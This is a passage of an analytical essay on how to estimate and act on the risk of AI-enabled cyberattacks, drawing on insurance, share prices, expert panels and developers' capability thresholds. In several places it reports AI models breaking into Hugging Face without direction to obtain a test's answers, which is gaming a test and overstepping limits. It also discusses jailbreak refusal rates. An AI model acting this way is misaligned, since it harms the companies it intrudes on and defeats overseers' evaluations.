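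Premiums include some money for events that hit many customers at once. Reinhart calculates that insurers should set aside 8 to 10 percent of premiums for these events, and suspects that some rivals count this money as profit. If AI doubled the expected cost of such events, a careful insurer would need to raise premiums by 8 to 10 percent. Prices fell by about 13 percent in 2025 alone, so ordinary competition could easily hide an increase of that size.

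Catastrophe bonds come closer to pricing the risk of a disaster. Investors who buy one lose some or all of their money if a specified event happens, so they demand extra interest. If they thought the chance of losing everything was 2 percent a year, they would want at least 2 percentage points more than a safe bond pays. But by mid-July only one new cyber bond had appeared in 2026, according to S&P Global Ratings, a $35 million bond covering outages at cloud computing companies. That market is too small to provide a reliable probability of an AI-driven catastrophe.

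### Shares in cybersecurity companies

Share prices have two advantages over premiums, since they can change within minutes and depend on profits expected many years ahead. Cowen (2026), in *Callum Williams on cybersecurity prices*, quoted the economics journalist Callum Williams, who observed that cybersecurity shares had fluctuated in recent weeks, but not by much compared with their past. They had risen far more in 2020–22 and fallen far more in 2022–23, and nobody had taken those movements as evidence about dangerous AI. Williams concluded that investors weren't expecting any big change. Cowen called this "hardly the final word" and added that he was more pessimistic than those numbers indicated.

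Williams's comparison is a good argument against treating a week's rise as proof of disaster. It is weaker evidence that AI hacking will cost little, because a security company's value depends on its own profits, not its customers' losses. The table shows which way several developments would most likely move such a company's shares relative to the rest of the market.

| What happens | Shares in security companies | Shares in likely victims |
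|---|---|---|
| Attacks become more frequent | Rise | Fall |
| Firms buy more protection out of fear | Rise | Fall slightly |
| Security products improve | Rise | Rise |
| AI developers sell cheaper protection | Fall | Rise |

A rise in security companies' shares isn't enough to tell the first three cases apart. Checking the share prices of likely victims would help, since more attacks should lower them and better security products should raise them. Two of these changes can also cancel each other out. If more attacks would add 20 percent to a security company's value and cheaper AI rivals would remove the same amount, its share price stays flat even though its customers are losing more.

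Security companies may also be unable to profit from a sudden surge in attacks. Satter (2026) reports in *Overwhelmed Cyber Firms Turn Away Hack Victims as AI-Powered Attacks Surge* that on 29 October the Israeli company Sygnia turned away as many victims as it had turned away between January and June, because its staff had no time for them. Most of the 16 firms in the Reuters survey he describes reported dramatic increases in breaches that month, many between 30 and 100 percent. Sygnia could raise its prices or hire more investigators, but its income would not rise in proportion to the number of victims.

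Williams wrote in September, before these attacks. Repeating his comparison with post-October prices would show whether investors had changed their minds, although they would have been reacting to the same news as everyone else.

### What a short seller has to get right

A short seller can be right about AI-enabled attacks and still lose money. This weakens Cowen's request for a list of short positions as a test of whether people who predict a crash sincerely expect one. Suppose a trader shorts $10,000 of shares in a retailer and pays 3 percent a year to borrow them. The shares rise by 8 percent a year for two years, to $11,664. Then an AI agent shuts down the retailer's warehouses and the shares fall by 15 percent, to about $9,900. The trader has gained less than $100 on the shares and paid about $600 in fees.

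The trader also has to choose the right company. If one retailer in 50 suffers such an attack each year, a trader who shorts all 50 gains an average of only 0.3 percent a year from attacks, a tenth of the borrowing fee. Even a correct choice may be profitable only briefly, because most breached firms in a study that CivAI described did no worse than others in the long run.

Shorting the whole market avoids that choice, but it would be worthwhile only if cyberattacks caused enormous losses. In August, Cowen mentioned an extra $100 billion a year. If listed companies bore all of it forever, and investors paid $20 for each dollar of yearly profit, shares would lose $2 trillion. That is between 1 and 2 percent of the value of the world's stock markets, which can move by as much in a single day. Someone who fully believed the $100 billion figure would have no more reason to short the market than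 Cowen did, so his test works only against people who predict much larger losses.

Some people who do fear much worse from AI have bought shares instead. In *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I*, the political commentator Yglesias (2026) wrote that the investment advice he got from people worried about AI safety was mostly optimistic. They told him to buy shares in the chipmaker Nvidia, and some recommended options that pay out only if the stock market rises sharply. They believe that AI will become extremely powerful and that this carries some risk of human extinction. Yglesias argued that the first belief matters much more to an investor, and that the opposite view, in financial terms, is that AI is a bubble. He found it a little embarrassing for them that their investments looked so much like those of AI optimists.

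Yglesias was writing about AI risk in general, but his argument also applies to hacking. If AI adds 5 percent to companies' profits and AI attacks take away 1 percent, shares should rise despite the large losses from attacks. A trader could try to isolate the effect of the attacks by buying firms that gain from AI and shorting firms with weak security, but would have to judge both groups correctly.

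In August, on Marginal Revolution, Cowen had complained that very smart people were making mistakes in financial economics, especially about selling short. He didn't say what the mistakes were, and he was writing before Yglesias, so he wasn't answering the point about rising shares. He could reply that people who expect AI attacks to drive up defence spending could buy shares in security companies and publish that position instead. The trade would still depend on the extra spending reaching those companies as profit and being larger than other investors already expected. Cowen said he was more pessimistic than share prices implied, which suggests that he too expected more trouble than investors did, but he didn't mention making a trade based on that view.

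## Qualitative analysis: what it can settle, and when speed favours it

Premiums and share prices combine every cause of loss into one total. Much of the analysis that governments and AI companies act on instead describes how an attack would happen, who could carry it out and what might stop them, often without giving a total. Such analysis can include numbers, but it counts as qualitative here if it doesn't combine them into the estimate of expected losses that Cowen wanted.

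### The step that limits an attack

Bottleneck analysis starts from a harm and works back to what an attacker would need to cause it. GovAI's *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?* starts from $100 billion of economic damage. GovAI estimates that this would take a blackout affecting around 100 million people for roughly a week. That is about $143 per person per day, a little over half of US daily output per person.

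GovAI estimates that a week-long blackout affecting 100 million people would be four orders of magnitude more disruptive than any cyberattack on a power grid so far. That blackout would total 700 million person-days without power, so the worst attack so far would total about 70,000 person-days. This is equivalent to 280,000 people losing power for six hours.

GovAI considered two ways to cause the larger blackout. Attackers could physically damage critical equipment, or they could start failures that cascade across the grid and then stop engineers from restoring power. GovAI concludes that the limit is operational capacity rather than any one narrow technical skill, because either approach would require attackers to coordinate many different skills against dozens to hundreds of targets.

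AI's effect on the scale of an attack depends on whether it eases the limiting step. Suppose attackers have working exploits for 60 substations, a way into 40 of them, and enough trained people to operate inside eight at once, so they can shut down eight. An AI that doubles the number of exploits leaves the total at eight, while one that lets each person handle five times as many substations raises it to 40. In a risk model that multiplies its factors, however, doubling any of them would double the result.

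Exploit-writing benchmarks are therefore weak evidence about this scenario. A better warning sign would be a small group running many dissimilar intrusions at the same time. The August 2026 print-management campaign only partly fit that description, because its victims all ran the same flawed software. Attackers targeting a grid would face different equipment at each utility, and engineers would be working against them.

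GovAI concludes that the $100 billion scenario is a poor trigger for costly measures designed specifically to prevent it. An AI that let less skilled attackers cause such a blackout would probably pose more serious risks in other domains. The strongest states may already be able to cause one, and fear of retaliation seems to deter them outside a war, so it is unclear how much AI would change the risk from them. GovAI considers attacks causing $10 billion of damage qualitatively easier and more useful for setting thresholds. At the same cost per person, $10 billion corresponds to a week without power for 10 million people, or about 17 hours for 100 million.

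This kind of argument can fail if its list of routes is incomplete. If attackers could take control of equipment at hundreds of utilities through one supplier's software update, they would need much less coordination than GovAI's analysis implies.

### Whether AI favours attackers or defenders

Other analysts look beyond single scenarios and consider whether AI will help attackers more than defenders. Andrew Lohn collected the arguments on both sides for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). His paper *Anticipating AI's Impact on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) considers how different levels of AI progress would strengthen, weaken or change each argument. The longer study behind it, CSET's *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, began with nine arguments for each side and 48 more about the character of cyber conflict.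 It lists 44 expected effects of AI, which the shorter paper groups into five categories.

| Category | Possible help to attackers | Possible help to defenders |
|---|---|---|
| Changes to the digital ecosystem | More code, greater complexity and reliance on a few AI providers | Fewer outside connections to monitor |
| Hardening digital environments | New flaws appear faster than defenders can fix them | AI installs updates, cleans up old code and checks networks |
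| Tactical aspects of digital engagements | Faster reconnaissance and exploit writing | Defenders can slow suspicious activity and run larger AI models |
| Incentives and opportunities | More people can attack, and they leave fewer clues | Hardened systems could make the new tools less effective than today's |
| Strategic effects on conflict and crisis | States can prepare attacks in time for a crisis and try more of them | Defenders may be able to inspect an attacker's AI agents |

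Lohn concludes that there is no single answer. For example, he asks whether AI would favour defenders if it made all cyber activity cheaper, since defenders spend much more than attackers. Suppose defenders spend $100 million a year, attackers spend $5 million, and AI halves all their prices. Defenders can buy the same protection for $50 million. Attackers still spend $5 million but launch twice as many attacks, which doubles losses. If losses were $40 million before the change, defenders are $10 million better off, but if losses were $80 million, they are $30 million worse off. Even whether defenders gain or lose therefore depends on amounts that a list of arguments doesn't contain.

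Lohn's approach is more useful for finding measures that help regardless of whether AI favours attackers or defenders. If operators can still run a power station by hand, an attack does less damage, whether or not it involved AI. Lohn also recommends more research on installing fixes without shutting systems down, and on software that engineers can mathematically prove secure. Even a very advanced AI couldn't break the guarantees such a proof covers.

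Two of his warnings from May 2025 look prescient. He noted that experts believe encryption algorithms are hard to break but haven't proved it, and in late 2026 AI models found weaknesses in some of them. He also advised operators of critical systems to rehearse for AI suddenly finding many flaws at once, and to consider temporarily shutting systems down. Seventeen months later, security agencies told website operators to fix PHP or go offline. An operator who had rehearsed would have been better prepared, even without knowing how likely the emergency was.

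However, Lohn makes nine recommendations without estimating their costs or ranking them. A government with $1 billion to spend couldn't use them to decide how to divide the money between provably secure software and emergency exercises.

Caleb Withers's 2025 report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) found that AI had historically helped defenders but that more autonomous systems could give attackers the advantage. Lohn and Withers both allow for either outcome, so events could hardly prove them wrong. But Lohn also states a condition that others can check. He expects AI to harden systems as long as defenders who use it can keep up with the discovery of new flaws. The backlog of unfixed flaws that VulnCheck found on Anthropic's list suggests that they weren't keeping up in 2026.

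### Official judgements in graded words

Governments often have to judge a threat from evidence they can't publish. *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, which Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) released in May 2025, draws on classified intelligence as well as academic and industry sources. It expresses its judgements in British intelligence analysts' standard terms, each of which stands for a range of probabilities.

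| Term | Approximate probability | Judgement in the assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 95–100% | A divide opens between systems that keep pace with AI threats and many that don't |
| Highly likely | 80–90% | More states and other groups gain AI tools for breaking into systems |
| Likely | 55–75% | AI makes security at scale increasingly important |
| Realistic possibility | 40–50% | Critical systems become more vulnerable to advanced attackers if defences lag |
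| Unlikely | 25–35% | Someone develops fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks by 2027 |
| Highly unlikely | 10–20% | None |
| Remote chance | 0–5% | Everyone has access to AI for cyber defence by 2027 |

The NCSC judged it "unlikely" that advanced attacks could be carried out without skilled people. Six months later Anthropic disclosed the Chinese spying campaign in which AI did most of the work, and in July 2026 OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face without anyone directing them. The Hugging Face attack may not count as "advanced". Even if it does, it doesn't show that the NCSC was wrong, because "unlikely" still meant a chance of about 30 percent. The NCSC had also warned that technical surprise was likely. But anyone who ignored the possibility because it was "unlikely" made a serious mistake.

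Five of the six key judgements contain the words "almost certainly", and most of them predict a direction of change. For instance, the NCSC expected AI to increase the frequency and intensity of cyber threats. A 1 percent increase would fit that judgement as well as a tenfold one. The judgement is a good reason to install updates faster, but it doesn't help a hospital decide whether to hire two more security staff or 20.

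Readers also attach different numbers to the same words. *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026) combined several studies of how people interpret such terms. On average, people took "likely" to mean 66 percent, which is within the official British range for that word, but they took "unlikely" to mean 20 percent, which is below its official range. Readers who don't look up the scale will therefore tend to underestimate the risk when the NCSC calls something "unlikely".

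These averages hide large differences between people. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) describes Mosteller and Youtz's synthesis of 20 studies, which found that populations broadly agreed on most of 52 expressions, with the notable exception of "possible". According to *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025), studies have found that "possible" can mean anything from 17 to 89 percent, with an average of 42 percent. This range is a concern for a scale that includes "realistic possibility".

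*Words or Numbers?* (2025) reports an experiment that randomly assigned people to see either terms used by the United Nations' climate panel or matching numbers, such as 75 percent for "likely". The group that saw the terms translated them into very different numbers.

Suppose an analyst writes that an attack causing $10 billion of damage is "unlikely" this year, and that spending $2 billion on stronger defences would prevent it. Two ministers could make opposite decisions and each believe that the analyst supports theirs. One who reads "unlikely" as a 10 percent chance expects the plan to prevent $1 billion of damage and rejects it, while one who reads it as 35 percent expects the plan to prevent $3.5 billion and approves it.

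The size of the damage can also affect how people interpret words for probability. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* cites experiments in which people took the same word to mean a higher probability when the consequences were more severe, even after researchers controlled for how common the events were. A reader who does this and then multiplies the probability by the damage counts the severity twice.

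### Thresholds that trigger action

AI companies use capability thresholds to decide in advance when they will act. OpenAI's framework rates dangerous cybersecurity abilities as High or Critical. A model is rated Critical if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and write working exploits for them without human help. It is also rated Critical if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets, given only a broad goal.

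OpenAI announced on 7 August 2026, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, that it could not rule out that its forthcoming model Astra was Critical. It had reached this conclusion the night before, after a few days of test results. It paused internal work with Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent.

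OpenAI confirmed the rating on 1 September, and its *Path to Astra* (2026) gives the evidence. Astra had written a series of exploits that let a web page escape a browser's protections and run commands on the computer. It had also combined flaws in a hardened operating system to give an ordinary user full control. In a test of exploit writing against a browser component, it had found and used two previously unknown flaws.

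OpenAI acted 25 days before it confirmed the rating, because doubt was enough to trigger the first measures. It did not have to estimate the global cost of a Critical model before deciding to isolate one. By comparison, SaferAI's expert study of a single ransomware scenario took about eight weeks.

The threshold was less help in deciding whether Astra was safe to release. OpenAI judged that its safeguards reduced the risk of severe harm enough to release it, and reported that Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in tests designed to trick it into helping with attacks. That was a large improvement on GPT-5.6 Sol, which refused 59 percent. But if each attempt has an independent 8.5 percent chance of success, someone who makes 20 attempts has an 83 percent chance of succeeding at least once.

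The true chance should be lower, because OpenAI also uses separate programs to screen for misuse and applies stricter rules to suspicious accounts. Whether 91.5 percent is enough depends on how much lower the chance is and how much harm a successful user could do. The definition of Critical includes neither quantity, so it can't show whether 91.5 percent is enough.

Jackson and colleagues reviewed the thresholds that developers had published by January 2026 and found similar gaps across the industry. Amazon's threshold refers to "material uplift" for a moderately skilled attacker, and Microsoft's to "meaningful uplift" for a less skilled one. Because companies don't define these words clearly, two teams could test the same model and reach opposite conclusions. Under most thresholds, a model just below the line counts as safe and one just above it as dangerous, with no probability given for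 either.

Many companies measure uplift against AI that is already available. Suppose each new model makes attackers 20 percent more effective than the last, and a company's threshold for concern is higher than 20 percent. After five models, attackers are about 2.5 times as effective, but no single release has crossed the threshold. Jackson and colleagues warn that such comparisons can gradually make intolerable risks seem normal.

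A few developers use numbers. Meta's framework refers to flaws that would take expert teams a month or more to find, and xAI defines a catastrophe as more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage from certain kinds of attack. OpenAI proposed a threshold for models that more than doubled an attacker's productivity but later dropped it, for reasons Jackson and colleagues could not establish.

Magic, a company that develops AI for programming, would act if a model made it at least ten times cheaper for an expert to find unknown flaws or break critical infrastructure. People could still dispute whether a model had crossed this threshold. As with the attack on the dental wholesaler, AI could cut computing and labour costs more than tenfold but the total cost by much less, so the answer would depend on which costs were counted.

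Jackson and colleagues also argue that developers focus too much on novel, sophisticated attacks. The August print-management campaign supports their argument, since it exploited publicly known flaws. A model could carry out a similar campaign without meeting OpenAI's definition of Critical, which requires the ability to exploit unknown flaws or attack well-protected targets.

### Two weeks to assess a new attack

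In November 2026 a panel of cryptographers had to advise on a threat whose cost nobody could estimate. Anthropic had used AI to study lattice cryptography, which hides secrets in high-dimensional grids that are easy to navigate only with the right key. Two American standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, use lattice cryptography to protect data from future quantum computers, which could break many older systems. Anthropic had found a new quantum attack on certain lattice problems with a regular structure like the one these standards use.

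Anthropic shared the results with several cryptographers on 16 November. Two weeks later their panel, the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), published its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). The panel was new and had 21 members, according to Newsroom America's *Anthropic Reports Advance in Lattice Cryptography, Says Current Security Systems Unaffected* (2026).

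The panel advised organisations already switching to the new standards to continue, even though the new attack might reasonably have led them to stop. Even against the smallest versions of the two standards, the attack would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations, a number with about 300 digits. A quantum computer could break the older systems with vastly less work, so waiting would leave organisations with weaker protection.

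The panel did use a number, a rough lower limit on the work an attack would take. It didn't need to know what a break would cost victims, because the limit was so high that no plausible error could reverse the advice. Even if the panel had overestimated the work a trillionfold, the attack would still take more than 2⁹⁶⁰ operations.

The panel expected others to improve the attack soon but didn't know whether any improvement would make the standards easier to break in practice. It therefore recommended measures that would help either way. It advised organisations to choose the highest security level they can support, combine methods that rely on different mathematics, and design systems in which they can quickly replace any one method. The panel also urged AI companies to report which systems had resisted attack and how hard they had tried to break them, so that failed attempts would count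 as evidence of security.

It already had reason to expect further discoveries. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) had described improved attacks on HAWK, a proposed digital signature method, and on a shortened version of the widely used AES cipher. Neither result affected systems in use.

Within days, on 2 December, the US National Security Agency issued a more urgent warning, calling for a faster move to quantum-resistant encryption, although officials saw no immediate threat (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*). British and Australian agencies and eight technology companies joined American agencies in urging faster adoption (Kovacs, 2026, *Governments, Tech Giants Urge Faster Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*).

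On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet today. The weaknesses don't affect the new American standards. Both companies had planned to move to those standards in several years, but now plan to do so in the first half of 2027. Their joint statement doesn't estimate the damage.

Outsiders can check the lattice results because Anthropic published them. The two companies are keeping the later methods secret to stop attackers from using them, so most readers have to decide whether to trust the warning. The companies have changed their own plans, which is some evidence that they take it seriously. But a small bank can't work out from this how much it would lose by finishing the same work in 2029, or how much it should pay to finish sooner.

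### When to act before the model is ready

A government can build a risk model to find out what hardening is worth, but it may suffer losses while it waits for the answer. Suppose hardening a system costs $1 billion and stops all further losses immediately. There is a 20 percent chance that a threat is real, and a real threat will cost *d* billion dollars a month for a year.

Hardening now costs $1 billion whether or not the threat is real. Doing nothing has an expected cost of 0.2 × 12*d*, or 2.4*d*. The government could also wait six months for a perfect model that reveals whether the threat is real, and harden only if it is. Waiting has an expected cost of 0.2 × (6*d* + 1), or 1.2*d* + 0.2.

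Waiting is cheaper than hardening now if *d* is below about $0.67 billion, and cheaper than doing nothing if *d* is above about $0.17 billion. If *d* is above the higher figure, six months of losses are too expensive to risk. If it is below the lower figure, even a threat known to be real would do less than $1 billion of damage in the remaining six months, so the model's result couldn't justify hardening.

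If the perfect model takes only two months, the expected cost is 0.4*d* + 0.2, and waiting is best when *d* is between $0.1 billion and $2 billion. Cutting the delay from six months to two therefore makes modelling worthwhile for a much wider range of threats.

The government might instead ask a panel of experts for an immediate judgement. Suppose the panel is right 80 percent of the time, whether or not the threat is real. It raises a correct alarm in 16 percent of cases and a false alarm in another 16 percent, and it misses a real threat in 4 percent. If the government hardens whenever the panel raises the alarm, its expected cost is 0.32 + 0.04 × 12*d*, or 0.32 + 0.48*d*.

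| Monthly loss if the threat is real | Harden now | Do nothing | Wait six months for a perfect model | Wait two months for a perfect model | Follow an immediate judgement that is 80% accurate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.15 billion | $1.00 billion | $0.36 billion | $0.38 billion | $0.26 billion | $0.39 billion |
| $0.4 billion | $1.00 billion | $0.96 billion | $0.68 billion | $0.36 billion | $0.51 billion |
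| $1 billion | $1.00 billion | $2.40 billion | $1.40 billion | $0.60 billion | $0.80 billion |
| $3 billion | $1.00 billion | $7.20 billion | $3.80 billion | $1.40 billion | $1.76 billion |

The panel beats the perfect six-month model whenever *d* is above about $0.17 billion, which includes every value of *d* for which waiting for that model had looked best. It never beats the perfect two-month model. The result also depends on the panel's accuracy, which is hard to know in advance. If the panel is right only 70 percent of the time and *d* is $0.4 billion, following it costs $0.67 billion, almost the same as waiting six months.

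The government can also use both the panel and the model, hardening at once if the panel warns of a threat and otherwise waiting six months for the model to detect any threat the panel missed. With *d* at $0.4 billion and a panel that is 80 percent accurate, this costs $0.46 billion, less than using either alone.

Two of the assumptions make the slow model look more useful than it would be. Real risk models aren't perfect, as SaferAI's wide ranges show. Hardening also takes time. If it takes three months, a government that waits six months for the model will be unprotected for nine. Waiting is then best only if *d* is between $0.33 billion and $0.67 billion.

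The thresholds are proportional to the cost of hardening. For a measure that costs $100 million instead of $1 billion, waiting six months is best only if *d* is between $17 million and $67 million. This is a good reason to take cheap precautions, such as keeping manual controls or rehearsing an emergency, on a quick judgement, and to save slow modelling for expensive ones.

Much can change during such a delay. Halstead and Righetti published the results of their survey on destructive worms at least seven months after collecting the first answers, and after the launch of Claude Mythos Preview. If the length of hacking task that AI can complete doubles every 4.7 months, it would have nearly tripled in seven months.

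The answers about early access for defenders came too late to inform Anthropic's release of Mythos, but the conditional forecasts may stay useful for longer. An estimate of the damage if AI can write elite exploits doesn't depend on when AI gains that ability, although better defences would gradually make the estimate too high.

The survey could still help with expensive measures. The median expert's answers implied that such AI would add $52 billion a year in damage, or about $4.3 billion a month. With a 20 percent chance of such AI and a six-month wait, waiting for a perfect answer would be best if hardening cost between $6.5 billion and $26 billion. If hardening cost less than that, a government should have bought it without waiting for the survey. These figures assume hardening would prevent all the added damage, which is optimistic.

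Quick judgements go out of date too. Transformer's *AI cyberrisk might be a bit overhyped* reported in 2025 that experts thought several factors were limiting the risk of catastrophic AI-enabled attacks, and its headline included the qualifier "for now at least". Less than a year later, Anthropic was restricting access to Mythos because of its capabilities. But a judgement that takes two weeks is easier to repeat. A panel as fast as the cryptographers' could reconsider a threat every three months using less than a sixth of its time.

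## Should people who warn of cyber risk state numbers?

The cryptographers gave useful advice without estimating victims' losses, so a warning can be worth acting on before anyone has estimated the harm. Cowen didn't deny this. On Marginal Revolution, he told people worried about AI hacking that they need not treat his exercise as a substitute for the safety measures they preferred. But he thought anyone who wanted to persuade doubters should say how large the harm would be. In a follow-up post there, he proposed, perhaps half in jest, that every expression of panic or despair about AI safety should come with "an estimated percentage of gdp footnote".

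### What a number adds

At the end of October, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in his AI newsletter (*AI #192*) that the recent wave of hacking had done no major damage because most of the important break-ins were the work of well-meaning security testers. He added that "we are playing on borrowed time" and that the luck would eventually run out. He may well be right, but he gave no amount and no date, so no outcome could prove him wrong. Cowen's own forecast in August, that costs would be low enough for people to "muddle through", has much the same weakness.

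If Mowshowitz had given a 60 percent chance of an attack causing more than $1 billion of damage before 2028, readers could check in January 2028 whether one had happened. Cowen described such forecasts as a simple way for worried people to prove themselves largely correct, "albeit with a lag".

Numbers can also show whether two people disagree, and about what. For example, GovAI asked separate questions about worms, and the answers showed that most of the gap between the experts and the report's authors came from disagreement over whether a strong state would release one. If they had all called the risk "serious", nobody would have seen where they differed.

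A third use of numbers is to compare risks. A hospital with $2 million to spend on either separating its networks or buying backup generators needs to express both risks in the same unit. SaferAI's researchers similarly argue that an AI company that never estimates harm cannot tell whether its safeguards have reduced it to an acceptable level.

They also argue that companies can easily revise verbal thresholds internally when they become inconvenient. A company that has promised to act on "meaningful uplift" can decide, once a model makes attackers 40 percent more effective, that 40 percent isn't meaningful. If it had promised to act at 30 percent, it would have to change the number, and outsiders might notice. OpenAI dropped its productivity threshold even after publishing it, but publication allowed Jackson and colleagues to see that the policy had changed.

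### Whether numbers calm people

Cowen hoped that exact figures, given as a share of GDP, would let everybody "calm down just a wee bit". But the following month, Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported that some numbers had set off an online panic. Millions of people had discovered that leading AI researchers routinely estimate the risk of human extinction, and that some put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10 or 20 percent, or far higher.

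The panic doesn't directly test Cowen's idea, because those numbers were probabilities of catastrophe rather than estimates of hacking losses. But it suggests that a number calms people only if it is lower than what they already feared. Someone who had never thought about extinction was comparing 10 percent with zero. The choice of unit also matters, since an extra $100 billion a year sounds more alarming than the same amount stated as a tenth of one percent of world output.

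Alarm is sometimes the right response. If the best estimate of the added cost were 5 percent of GDP a year, Cowen's footnote ought to frighten people. He hopes that stating numbers will reduce alarm, but that depends on his expectation that the numbers will be low, and he and the people he was addressing disagree partly about that.

### False precision and anchoring

A figure can make a forecaster seem to know more than anyone does. The post *rationality is not reversed irrationality*, on the forum LessWrong, criticised Cowen's request, and a reader asked its writer for a rough forecast. The writer, who was worried about AI hacking but admitted to knowing little about cybersecurity, declined, thinking that a poor numerical analysis would be worse than none. The writer also thought that any figure would probably soon be out of date and that the time would be better spent on understanding the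 qualitative questions.

This is a reasonable answer from one person without expertise, but it would be less convincing from an organisation that wants governments to spend billions of dollars. Cowen asked whether the exercise wasn't worth the effort if the danger was so important. It can now take quite little effort, because an AI forecasting system can give at least a rough answer for a few dollars.

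A forecaster who knows little can also give a wide range, such as "between $5 billion and $500 billion a year." Unlike the word "serious," this range shows how uncertain the forecaster is and that they consider both zero and $5 trillion unlikely.

Readers often remember the central figure and forget the range. Anderson and colleagues declined to give a total partly for this reason, and the extra $100 billion that Cowen cited may have lost its caveats in the same way.

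A weak figure can also distort later estimates, because people who have seen a number tend to keep their own estimates close to it, even if they know it has little basis. Psychologists call this anchoring. If a minister first hears a forecast of $100 billion, a later estimate of $10 billion or $1 trillion may seem implausible. Researchers can reduce the problem by collecting every expert's estimate before sharing any of them, as Murray and colleagues did, although a published baseline may still have influenced their experts.

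If careful researchers don't publish a number, readers can still anchor on someone else's. The first figure a minister sees may be one like eSentire's $9.5 trillion.

### Should sceptics give numbers too?

Many of Cowen's critics accused him of an "isolated demand for rigor", a phrase that the blogger Scott Alexander popularised for applying a strict standard only to claims one doubts. The same accusation appears in the LessWrong post. It is partly fair, because a sceptic who expects the economy to cope is also making a forecast. Someone who opposes a $10 billion safeguard as too expensive implies that it would prevent less than $10 billion of harm.

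Cowen answered on Marginal Revolution that he should not have to demand anything, and that people worried about AI should be eager to provide rigour whether or not anyone else does. This is good advice for people who want to change policy, but it doesn't explain why sceptics should be exempt. A government that decides to do nothing also relies on an estimate of future losses, even if nobody has written it down.

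Cowen partly met his own standard with his September estimate of rising American cyber costs, although the estimate covered all causes, not only AI.

The same month, Cowen told readers to ask who was insisting on data and who was trying to talk them out of focusing on it. The answer may reveal something about people's motives, but people can also object to data because it measures the wrong thing, as security companies' share prices may. In August he had said that the debate resembled "an extended exercise in personal anxiety management". The self-described speculative LessWrong post suggested in response that Cowen was dismissing the warnings to manage his own anxiety, but neither claim helps estimate the cost of an attack.

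The post makes a more useful point about strict rules in general, which is that the surest way to avoid one kind of mistake is to accept every mistake of the opposite kind, as people do when they avoid misplaced trust by never trusting anyone. A government that ignored every warning without a number would avoid some panics, but it would also ignore an engineer who had found a way into a water company's controls and had no idea what an attack would cost. The post accepts that predictions might improve on average if everybody followed Cowen's rules, because fear distorts much of the discussion. But the rules could still exclude the few people whose unquantified judgement is best.

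A compromise would be to ask for numbers from anyone who proposes or opposes an expensive policy, but to let anyone report a danger without giving a number. Cowen's footnote would require numbers more broadly, even for an expression of grief.

### Harms that GDP measures badly

GDP is the value of what a country produces in a year. Expressing a loss as a share of GDP makes it easy to compare with a recession or a military budget. But many harms from hacking do not reduce output. An intruder who publishes a clinic's psychiatric records may cost the economy almost nothing, yet nobody can make the records private again.

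Economists have a standard way to put a price on deaths. American policymakers value a life at roughly $10 million, and the Stanford economist Charles Jones starts from that figure in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?* At that price, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's output per person. If the risk is spread over two decades, spending about 5 percent of GDP a year could be justified, provided the money removed most of the risk. Jones compares this with the Covid pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4 percent of GDP in response to a mortality risk of around 0.3 percent.

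His calculation expresses even a threat to everyone's life as a share of GDP. For smaller threats, the same method can produce a figure that looks negligible. If attacks on hospitals had a one in 100 chance each year of killing 1,000 Americans, the expected loss would be ten lives, or $100 million. That is about 0.0003 percent of American GDP, which wouldn't help a hospital decide whether to train its staff to work without computers.

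A single percentage also doesn't distinguish steady losses from rare disasters. An expected cost of 0.1 percent of American GDP could mean losing $31 billion every year, or a 1 in 100 chance each year of losing $3.1 trillion. Businesses could absorb the steady loss, but the disaster might cause a depression. Cowen's footnote would be more informative if it gave both the probability of the event and its size.

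For some events, nobody can give a reliable probability, a situation economists call Knightian uncertainty. Andrew Leigh, an economist and Australian government minister, discussed it in a lecture (Australian Treasury, 2026). He said that standard economic tools work well for small changes and for risks that people can price, but less well for unlikely events of enormous scale. He still thought abandoning cost–benefit analysis would be a mistake, because it gives people a disciplined way to think about how much they could lose.

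One option is to estimate the damage from an attack separately from its probability. In *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, Daniel Carpenter (2026) points out that the American government has for years required insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and he proposes the same exercise for the most severe AI risks. Insurers could estimate the cost of a week-long power outage in Texas without agreeing on how likely AI is to cause one. The estimate would show how much money the government might need to have available, though it wouldn't be a forecast.

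### What a harmless break-in can teach

An incident can be evidence of a costly problem even if the incident itself costs little. The Hugging Face attack would add little to a count of losses, but it showed that AI models would break into a real company to get the answers to a test.

Before asking for numbers, Cowen had commented on how mild the incident was. Scott Alexander replied in Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* that a mild cough may be the first symptom of cancer, the first bomb at Pearl Harbor might have hit an empty part of a ship, and a hurricane may start with light rain. In each case the first sign confirms that the danger is real, but its mildness is little evidence of what will follow. Alexander argued that people need not judge the danger from a single case, because they already know how harmful hacking can be and that AI keeps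 improving.

An invented example shows when he is right. An analyst thinks runaway AI agents are equally likely to cause no break-ins or 20 a year. One break-in in 100 does $1 billion of damage, and the rest cost almost nothing, so the analyst expects losses of $100 million a year. Then an agent breaks into a company but does no damage. The analyst can now rule out no break-ins, so expected losses double to $200 million a year.

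Cowen's inference is stronger if the analyst is also unsure how harmful such break-ins are. The analyst might think it equally likely that one in 100 does $1 billion of damage or that half of them do. A harmless case then raises the probability of the milder view from 50 to 66 percent. Expected losses still rise, from about $2.6 billion to $3.5 billion a year, because the analyst has also learned that such break-ins happen. If the analyst had already been certain that they happen, the harmless case would have lowered the estimate. Alexander and Cowen therefore disagree partly about what people learned from the incident.

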